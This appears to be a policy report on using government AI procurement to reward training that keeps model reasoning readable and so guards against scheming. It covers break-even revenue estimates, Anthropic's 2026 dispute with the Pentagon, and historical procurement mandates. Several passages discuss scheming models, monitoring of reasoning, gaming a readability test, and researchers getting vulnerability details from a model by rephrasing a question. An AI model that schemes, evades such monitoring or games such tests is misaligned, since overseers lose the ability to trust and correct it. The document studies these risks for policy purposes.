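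The same deal gives agencies a discount on Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. Defenders of government networks have an unusually good argument for an exemption, because attackers won't limit themselves to models with readable reasoning. Intelligence agencies could make the same argument. These two groups are also the most likely to run expensive agents, so exempting them would remove a good part of the revenue that gives developers a reason to comply.

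A developer that expects exemptions will discount the threat. If it thinks there is an even chance that officials will back down, its break-even loss falls by half, to 0.4% for Anthropic and about 0.7% for OpenAI. An even chance is not too high an estimate, since the Department of Health and Human Services was still paying for Claude eight months after the president had ordered departments to stop using it.

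Governments that want a compliant model could reward its developer instead of punishing the others, for example by giving up their discounts. If governments paid list price for the same amount of use, Anthropic and OpenAI would receive about $950 million more a year, nearly all of it profit. If serving costs 30% of list price, Anthropic's break-even loss would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%, and OpenAI's from 0.9% to 3.0%. That would cover a delay of about 19 days for Anthropic and six weeks for OpenAI. This is probably the cheapest improvement available, but it would conflict with the job of an agency that negotiates savings.

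### Paying developers directly

Governments could also pay developers for their lost profit instead of buying their products. If Anthropic lost 5% of its $68 billion in revenue, or $3.4 billion, it would lose $1.5 billion in gross profit at Rolfes's 44% margin. A government could offset that loss by paying Anthropic the same amount each year.

The table does the same for both companies, using the middle estimates of lost revenue. The 85% column is a better guide if their computing costs are fixed for the next year or two, because lost sales would then come almost entirely out of profit.

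| Capability penalty | Lost revenue, both companies | Yearly payment at a 44% margin | Yearly payment at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Three months | $8.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Six months | $26.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $22.4 billion |

The US government could afford the payments in the first two rows. A payment of $3.9 billion is 2.8% of what it spends on technology each year, and about a twelfth of what the Pentagon wants for its sovereign AI arsenal. The six-month payment would take at least 8% of the technology budget, which is a lot to pay for a weaker product.

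To give the two companies the same profit through purchases as through direct payments, governments would have to buy about $8.7 billion of AI services a year at normal margins to offset a three-month penalty, compared with about $1.1 billion now. Governments would get services for that money, so purchases are the better deal if agencies value the services at more than they cost to supply, which is 56 cents on the dollar with a 44% margin. But at nearly eight times the current volume, many agencies would probably have run out of useful things to do with more AI, and direct payments would then be better.

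The nearest precedent is the advance purchase commitment, in which governments promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet so that companies will develop it. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine, with payment due only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. In an earlier scheme, five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries. Manufacturers had to promise to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return they earned an extra $3.50 on each of the early doses.

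The pneumococcal fund was about as large as the payment that would cover a 5% revenue loss at Anthropic. But the fund was spread over many years, while Anthropic would need the payment every year, and the payment would have to grow with the company. If Anthropic's revenue were $300 billion in 2030, the middle of Rolfes's base case, covering a 5% loss at the same margin would cost $6.6 billion a year.

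Vaccine makers had little reason to serve poor countries without the fund, because few buyers there could pay enough. The promised money was most of what they could hope to earn from those patients. Frontier developers already have more than $100 billion a year in other sales, and a government payment would have to compete with that revenue. Regulators can test a vaccine and officials can count the doses, but checking how a developer trained its models would take auditors inside the company.

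Developers would have reason to exaggerate the penalty, since only they know how much better their models would have been without the practice. They could also collect money for things they already do. OpenAI says it limited its looped design to keep the reasoning legible, and presumably it would have done so without a subsidy. A government could reduce overpayment by having companies bid and paying the one that would adopt the practice for the least money. The winner would probably be the developer with the least to lose, quite possibly one whose models few people use.

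## What the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed

In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, and kept refusing when the Trump administration also threatened its sales to military contractors, a loss its executives estimated at billions of dollars.

The dispute is the most direct test so far of the government's buying power over a frontier developer, but it is an imperfect test of whether the government could use that power to set conditions on training. Complying would have changed Anthropic's contracts without making its models weaker, and the government wanted fewer safety limits rather than more.

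### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two.

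On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, extending to all suppliers what had been a request to one company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was meanwhile exchanging draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

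Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might expose military systems to sabotage. He also threatened to stop the company from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

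The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, the government had never publicly given this label to an American company, and usually applies it to companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei.

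OpenAI had a deal to put models on the Pentagon's classified systems within hours. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company accepted "any lawful purpose" terms but insisted that the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some of OpenAI's senior staff were uncomfortable with the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "sloppy" and began revising it.

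### The government's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, said a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials phone the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

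Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic explained that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. This worry is reasonable because nobody can fully inspect a trained model, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other developers' models. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

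### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and one of the designations. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, though they agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

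The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond, and misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had no technical means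 of enforcing its two limits in the Pentagon's version.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

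| Government action | What it covered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies' use of Claude | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government concedes it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under a defence purchasing law | National security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
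| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | The Pentagon's own use, and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, with the rehearing request pending |

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its supplier. A simple condition on government purchases therefore looks fairly safe in law. The courts disagreed about what the government could do beyond controlling its own purchases.

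### What Anthropic expected to lose

The government's existing payments to Anthropic were trivial beside the company's $14 billion run rate. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) puts the State Department's first contract at $19,000, on top of the $2 million from the Pentagon. But the company had forecast more than $500 million in public-sector recurring revenue for 2026. Its executives described much bigger losses in court filings, which The Standard summarises.

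| Revenue at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million, lost immediately |
| 2026 revenue from work for the Defense Department | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department | A loss of 50% to 100% |
| All 2026 revenue | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars" |

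Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave the last estimate, "multiple billions", after allowing for the chance that some customers would read the ban narrowly. That means at least $2 billion. In February Anthropic was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026, according to Kahn, and $2 billion is 11% of $18 billion. Anthropic expected to lose $150 million of Defense Department contracts, which leaves $1.85 billion of the $2 billion minimum. The potential loss in the rest of its business was therefore roughly 12 times the direct loss.

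The damage would have been far worse if courts had enforced Hegseth's ban as he wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the ban "a death blow" because it would have cut Anthropic off from partners such as Amazon. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military.

The executives also gave examples of deals already in trouble ten days after the announcement:

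- One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which wiped out more than $100 million in expected sales.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- A customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

These add up to about $300 million, a small part of the billions that Rao feared, and some of the negotiations may have recovered. But few of these customers were defence contractors. Banks hesitated even though they had no legal reason to avoid Claude, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

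On 5 March, four days before the filings, Amodei told customers that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of them unaffected, which makes the executives' figures look high. Both accounts can be honest, because Amodei was describing the Pentagon's formal letter, which covered only work on Pentagon contracts, while the executives were describing what would happen if customers obeyed Hegseth's much broader post. Microsoft's lawyers agreed with Amodei, and the company kept Claude available to everyone except the Pentagon.

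### What happened to its revenue

Any losses from the dispute were not visible in Anthropic's growth figures. Anthropic announced on 6 April that its run rate had passed $30 billion. The number of business customers spending at least $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in less than two months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) took this as a sign that the dispute had hurt growth less than feared.

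Anthropic could have lost $2 billion a year to the ban without anyone outside the company noticing it in the published totals. Its revenue run rate grew from $14 billion to $30 billion in about eight weeks, or roughly 1.4% a day, so a loss of that size would have set it back by only about five days. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Most of the growth probably came from demand for its coding tools, which was surging before the dispute began.

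Lin's injunction also limited the damage, and she gave little weight to revenue figures from after it. The injunction explains some of the later growth but little of the growth up to April, because the ban was in full force for 27 days of those eight weeks and Anthropic announced the $30 billion only 11 days after the injunction. But large customers take time to cancel contracts, and many contractors were still working out how to replace Claude when Lin blocked the ban.

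Refusing the Pentagon also brought Anthropic some business. Amodei told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. The appeals court cited this as evidence that the company had gained financially. But consumer subscriptions are a small part of Anthropic's revenue, so new sign-ups can't account for much of a $16 billion increase. Goodwill from companies might matter more. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, told Bloomberg that some customers respected Anthropic for showing its principles.

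In October, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that it might still suffer "material revenue losses" from the order and the designation, Business Standard reports.

### Why the pressure didn't work

The Pentagon's buying power won some concessions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and it had already allowed the Pentagon to do things that ordinary customers couldn't, including offensive cyber operations. It refused to give up only the two limits it cared about most. This roughly matches the break-even calculation, in which a contract worth about 1% of revenue can justify small concessions but not large ones.

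The larger threat to Anthropic's commercial sales also failed, at least in the short run. Hegseth made it before Amodei refused, but Amodei had reason to think it was partly a bluff. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, immediately predicted that courts would quickly throw out any attempt to control contractors' unrelated business, and they did. A lawful threat of the same size might have worked better.

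There was also reason to doubt that the Pentagon wanted to go through with the ban. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The Pentagon also couldn't replace Claude quickly. By mid-June it had moved about two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. In September officials expected to finish moving classified work by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

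Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence about how it would respond to a condition on training. The company said that dropping the two limits would undermine the purpose it was founded for, whereas a rule meant to prevent scheming would serve an aim it already favours, so it might accept a fairly large loss of revenue. OpenAI's quick agreement shows that a government can get its terms from a developer that sees little harm in them. Neither developer was asked to give up capability, which costlier training may require.

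### The June export restrictions

In June the government used a power that directly affected Anthropic's other customers. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon for months, but it complied with this order immediately. It took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

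A test by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly triggered the restrictions. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, writes that Amazon's researchers got information about software vulnerabilities from Fable 5 by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. The government later lifted the restrictions.

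This power is much stronger than purchasing, as a rough comparison shows. If the restricted models supplied a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, losing them for a month would cost the company about $570 million at the third quarter's sales rate, about as much as governments pay it in a year. The real loss would be smaller if customers switched to its older models and larger if they left for a rival.

Officials could in theory threaten to restrict any model whose reasoning they can't read. But that would be regulation, and in June the government regulated without published standards. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government had judged the danger. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, expected a chilling effect on research and thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

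The episode could also make developers less willing to share test results with the government. Amazon shared one, and Anthropic lost its best model for weeks. A condition on training depends heavily on developers' candour, because only a developer's staff know how it trained a model.

### Could pressure through contractors support a training condition?

A condition that covered military contractors would put far more of a developer's revenue at risk than one that covered only government purchases. The table applies the earlier break-even formula and the middle estimates of lost sales to two versions of this condition. It uses $500 million for "hundreds of millions", a middle reading, and $2 billion for "multiple billions", the lowest reading.

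| Contractors must avoid a non-compliant developer | Revenue at risk | Affordable delay if yearly revenue is $18 billion | Affordable delay if yearly revenue is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their work for the Pentagon | $500 million | 1.3 months | 15 days |
| In all their business | $2 billion | 3.8 months | 1.7 months |

When the dispute began, Anthropic expected to earn at least $18 billion in 2026. It will probably earn about $50 billion. The right-hand column assumes that its sales to contractors haven't grown since March, which is surely too pessimistic, so the true figure is probably between the two columns. Even the narrower version might offset a delay of several weeks, compared with about 11 days for all of Anthropic's direct government revenue.

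Only the narrower version seems lawful. The government admitted that no statute allowed it to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the appeals court upheld a ban that covers only work for the Pentagon. Even so, the ban could lead some contractors to stop using Anthropic's products for other work too. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using them entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses Claude throughout its software teams may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove that nobody used it on a military project.

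The appeals court's reasoning might support a rule about scheming. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability can make a model a supply-chain risk, officials could argue that a model with unreadable reasoning is a greater risk. But the same argument would apply to every frontier developer to some degree. The government could not exclude them all, so it would need a published threshold that at least some of them could meet.

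Contractors would bear much of the cost of a training condition. Trade associations told Lin that members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced having to rebuild products that contained work done with Claude. The members had little notice and no clear guidance on the rules. A training condition with a published standard and a year's warning would avoid much of this disruption. Contractors couldn't check a developer's training themselves, so the government would have to do that and give them a list of approved models.

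The loss of trust would be harder to avoid. The CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has left contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Seventeen former officials from both parties told the court that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. A developer that gets 1% of its revenue from governments could decide that government work isn't worth the danger. Leaving would protect it from losing a contract, but not from a rule that covers its other customers.

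Developers would also worry that the condition might change. In 2026 the administration punished Anthropic for keeping safety limits. A later administration might use the same powers to require safer training, and the one after that might treat the resulting model as too restricted for military use. Costly training takes months to adopt and affects every later model, so a developer would want some assurance that the rule would last. An act of Congress would provide more than a clause in a Pentagon contract, which the next defense secretary could remove with a memo.

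## Earlier cases: how large a buyer government had to be to shape a technology

The US government has gotten computing companies to make costly changes to what they sell to everyone else only while it bought about a third or more of their output. When it bought a small share, it succeeded only if vendors could meet its conditions cheaply in the product they already sold to everyone. These thresholds are rough because they come from a handful of cases, and good sales figures exist mainly for chips.

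### Silicon transistors and integrated circuits

In the early 1950s manufacturers made most transistors, the tiny switches and amplifiers in electronic equipment, from germanium, which was easier to purify than silicon and handled high frequencies better at room temperature. But the armed forces wanted parts that worked in extreme heat and cold, and silicon transistors did. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, describes how Texas Instruments set out to be the first company to offer the military a silicon transistor. It succeeded in 1954 and had no competition for three years.

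The government bought between 36% and 48% of American semiconductors each year from 1955 to 1960, and in the middle and late 1950s it paid roughly twice what private customers paid. It got manufacturers to invest in silicon, which was worse than germanium on one measure. This is a rare example of buyers paying for a material despite a capability penalty. The penalty turned out to be temporary because silicon easily forms a layer of insulating oxide, which made it the better material for integrated circuits. Silicon production overtook germanium production in 1966. A costly training practice might also have unexpected benefits, but a developer can't plan on them.

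An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first ones cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, and only military and aerospace buyers cared enough about size and power use to pay that. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

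Slomovic gives the yearly sales that followed. The last column applies the formula used earlier for Anthropic's and OpenAI's break-even loss.

| Year | All integrated circuits sold | Sold to the US government | Government share | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | No other customers |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | More than 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | More than 100% |
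| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | More than 100% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | More than 100% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | 75% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | 58% |

Until 1966 the government was worth more to the average chipmaker than all its commercial customers combined. This let the government make demands that companies normally resist. For example, it wanted a second supplier for each part, so companies shared their know-how with competitors. New firms didn't mind much, because customers were more willing to rely on a small company's chip if a large one also made it.

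The government's spending on chips rose every year and by 1968 was 29 times its 1962 level. Its share fell only because commercial sales grew from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Government orders helped create the commercial market that made the government a minor customer, since manufacturers cut their costs as they gained experience. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average price would drop from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

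Orders seem to have mattered more than research grants. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce wrote that much of the new technology came from research that companies paid for themselves. An MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that practically none of the major semiconductor inventions came directly from military-sponsored projects.

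### What happened when the share fell

The government's share of all semiconductor sales, a broader category than integrated circuits, fell from 25% in 1968 to 6% in 1973, then rose to 12% in 1977. The government spent less on semiconductors in 1973 than in 1960, while the industry had grown more than sixfold.

Commercial chipmakers gradually lost interest in military work. The armed forces needed parts that could withstand more heat and radiation, and they had their own strict reliability programme. They also expected companies to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, which could be far longer than a commercial product lasted. In 1979 the Pentagon started paying companies directly to develop advanced military chips, at a planned cost of about $200 million that had grown to nearly $1 billion by 1988. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because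 they feared that secrecy rules would stop them from using the results commercially.

When the government accounted for roughly a tenth of sales, it could no longer get some of the best chipmakers to do special work just by being a customer. By the break-even formula, a 12% share should justify losing about 13% of other sales, and making military chips didn't require companies to lose any. The formula leaves out engineers' time, which a fast-growing company can usually spend more profitably on its main customers, so it may overstate governments' influence on AI developers, whose researchers and computing power are also scarce.

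### The Orange Book

The Pentagon's computer security ratings of the 1980s are a closer parallel to a condition on AI training, because the higher ratings required vendors to change how they developed a product as well as what it did. Agencies wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without security clearance could also use, and in 1970 an expert panel reported that the technology of the time couldn't do this safely. The government first paid contractors to build secure systems, then switched to publishing criteria and rating commercial products against them, hoping vendors would compete for government sales. A new centre at the National Security Agency published the criteria in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book for its cover.

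The most useful account of what followed is *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015). Steven Lipner reviewed a draft of the criteria and later ran a secure-computer project at Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker. The evaluation counts below come from his paper and include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Class | What the vendor had to provide | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
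|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None needed |
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and a record of what each user did | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | The same, with a formal security model and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design of the security core fits the model | 5 |
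| A1 | Mathematical proof that it does | 4 |

The big step is from C2 to B1. In a class C system, the owner of a file decides who may read it, but if the owner runs a program with hidden malicious code, the program can copy the file to anyone. In a class B system, every file has a classification and every user a clearance, and a program that has read a secret file can't write to an unclassified one, so even a malicious program can't leak the secret that way. Computer scientists were trying to protect users from software that appears to work for them while covertly doing something else, which is also the worry about scheming AI models.

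The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to get a C2 rating, add labels, and then, as demand grew, build the B2 to A1 systems that agencies really needed. Some vendors expected the same. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had a rating of B2 or higher. Of the 76 evaluations up to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 were higher.

The ratings cost more than vendors had expected. The Orange Book required little documentation for the lower classes, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents for those classes too. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers never used. Evaluators also had the final say on what the criteria meant, and vendors found the process opaque and one-sided.

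A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF software, which controlled access to files on mainframes, as a likely C2 product. RACF received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't make sure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system down too much. The penalty was small, and a competing product, ACF2, included the check and got its C2 at about the same time.

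### Why Digital cancelled its secure system

Digital began planning an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981. It had a working prototype by 1984, and by late 1989 customers were testing it outside the company. The developers worked on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from Digital's own network, so that nobody could secretly plant code in the system. The security core had almost 50,000 statements. In 1990 Lipner, the responsible manager, cancelled the project because he thought too few customers would buy the system.

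The long development time was a large part of the problem. The VAX models the system ran on had become slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The system was designed for many people sharing one computer, but much of the market had moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix all this, but didn't expect sales to repay the cost. Export controls would have made it hard to sell the system even to close NATO allies.

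Honeywell shipped an A1 system called SCOMP, but sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating. Honeywell decided to stop doing the mathematical proofs. A company that had never built an A1 system would have had even less reason to pursue that 5%.

Agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids, but often relaxed the requirement because less secure products were cheaper and more modern. This made the market for secure systems smaller than it looked and raised the cost of each system, which gave the next agency more reason to ask for an exception. Agencies that want the strongest AI model would also be tempted to relax their requirements.

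Mandatory labels weren't much use to commercial customers, who had no classified files. Even the Navy found an experimental message system with such labels almost unusable. Schaefer, who helped develop the criteria, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. By the 1990s most interesting security problems involved networks. A rule about readable reasoning could similarly go out of date if developers change how models think or find a better way to monitor them.

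Lipner concludes that the harm probably outweighed the benefits, and that the government wasn't a big enough market to fundamentally change how vendors built products. The ratings may not have improved security much either. When independent researchers started finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, rated products held up no better than unrated ones. In 2014 the American successor to the rating programme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because they weren't worth the cost. A purchasing condition on AI training could likewise do little to reduce scheming even if every developer met it, since nobody has yet measured how much any training practice reduces it.

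### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the Pentagon's software used at least 450 programming languages and dialects, by one widely cited estimate, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. The Pentagon commissioned a new language, Ada, to replace them. It required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983, and in 1987 it extended the requirement to most of its other software. It also hoped that commercial programmers would adopt the language.

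Few commercial developers adopted Ada, the Pentagon's programming language. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a Pentagon-commissioned study by the National Research Council, cites an estimate that Ada accounted for only 2% of American computer applications. Of more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in newspaper job advertisements, fewer than 3% were for Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++. Early Ada compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, were slow, unreliable and expensive. Programmers also had reason to worry that specialising in a military language would limit their careers.

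The Pentagon couldn't enforce the rule even on its own projects. A project that wanted to use another language had to get a waiver from a very senior office. The armed services granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the study, yet by 1994 only a third of mission-critical code in conventional languages was in Ada. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Most projects that broke the rule evidently didn't ask for a waiver. Some managers feared that a request would make them look bad, and a few avoided asking by using Ada where it was a poor choice.

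Ada did well in weapons, where the Pentagon was nearly the only customer and no commercial product could do the job. The National Research Council judged that Ada gave the military better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, though it admitted that the data were incomplete. In payroll, logistics and office systems, the requirement to use Ada kept agencies from using good commercial software. The council's committee recommended requiring Ada only for warfighting software, and spending about $15 million a year on Ada tools or else dropping the requirement entirely.

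The Pentagon dropped its Ada mandate in 1997. Keller, a journalist covering military electronics, reported at the time that an executive at Rational Software, one of the two main sellers of Ada tools, thought the change might even help the language. Many engineers resented Ada because the government had forced it on them.

### The OSI mandate

The government tried something similar with computer networks. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a set of international standards meant to let machines from different manufacturers communicate. From 1990, a federal rule required agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network products. But many machines already used TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, which universities and software companies had spread widely and often included free with the Unix operating system. An agency could buy equipment that met the OSI rule and keep using TCP/IP, because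 the people it wanted to communicate with used it. In 1995 the government let agencies choose other standards.

Vendors had to write and support OSI software that few customers used, which they could afford as long as they could also sell TCP/IP. Similarly, if a government required an AI developer to offer a model with readable reasoning but didn't check which model officials used, the developer could end up supporting a model that few of them used.

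### When a small share was enough

The government did get most major computer vendors to meet the Orange Book's C2 class. In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors then submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, and agencies could hardly buy a commercial system that hadn't been evaluated. Because ordinary products already had the rating, agencies didn't need to choose security over price or speed.

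C2 was much cheaper to achieve than A1. Vendors had to add features such as better access controls and logs of users' actions, and pay for the paperwork, but they didn't need to redesign the system. They could also sell the improved system to everyone. Companies had some use for those features, and operating systems still have them today. Lipner thinks vendors might have added them anyway, so the policy may have sped up a change that was already coming.

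A rating could also mean less than it seemed to. As of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had its C2 rating only for a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled, a setup hardly anyone used. An AI developer could similarly pass a test of whether its model's reasoning is readable by using settings its customers never choose.

Federal rules on encryption have lasted longer. Since the mid-1990s, agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information have had to use modules that an approved laboratory has tested against the FIPS 140 standard. Vendors put their encryption code in one small module, have it tested, and use it in many products. Microsoft and Apple do this with the operating systems they sell to everybody. Testing is slow, and a vendor may have to repeat it after changing the code, but the rule doesn't apply to the rest of the product. Customers who don't need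 the tested module lose almost nothing by having it.

### How the cases compare with AI

Good figures for the government's share of operating system, software and network sales are scarce, so the table describes most of those shares in words.

| Case | Condition | Government's share of sales | Cost to vendors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon transistors, 1950s | Work in extreme temperatures | 36–48% of semiconductors | Hard to make, worse at high frequencies | Silicon became the standard material |
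| Integrated circuits, 1962–68 | Small, light and reliable | 100%, falling to 37% | High at first, but buyers paid for it | Created a large commercial industry |
| Military chips, 1970s | Special testing and very long production | 6–12% of semiconductors | Engineers' time, small and uncertain orders | Leading companies lost interest |
| Orange Book B2 to A1 | Redesigned security core, formal methods | Small; Honeywell expected 5% more sales from A1 | Up to a decade of work | Few products, then abandoned |
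| Orange Book C2 | Access controls and user records | Small | Modest features, much paperwork | Most major vendors complied |
| Ada, 1983–97 | Write software in one language | Nearly all of weapons software, a small part of the rest | New tools and training | Lasted in weapons, failed elsewhere |
| OSI, 1990–95 | Support a particular set of network standards | Small | A second set of network software | Agencies kept using TCP/IP |
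| Encryption modules, since the 1990s | Independent test of one component | Small | Testing fees and delays | Major vendors comply |

AI developers resemble the chipmakers of the 1970s more than those of the early 1960s. Governments supply about 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, while the lowest government share in the semiconductor figures is 6%. The government was the chip industry's first important customer, and companies designed products with its needs in mind. It began buying chatbots only after consumers and businesses had made them a large industry, so developers have never depended on its orders.

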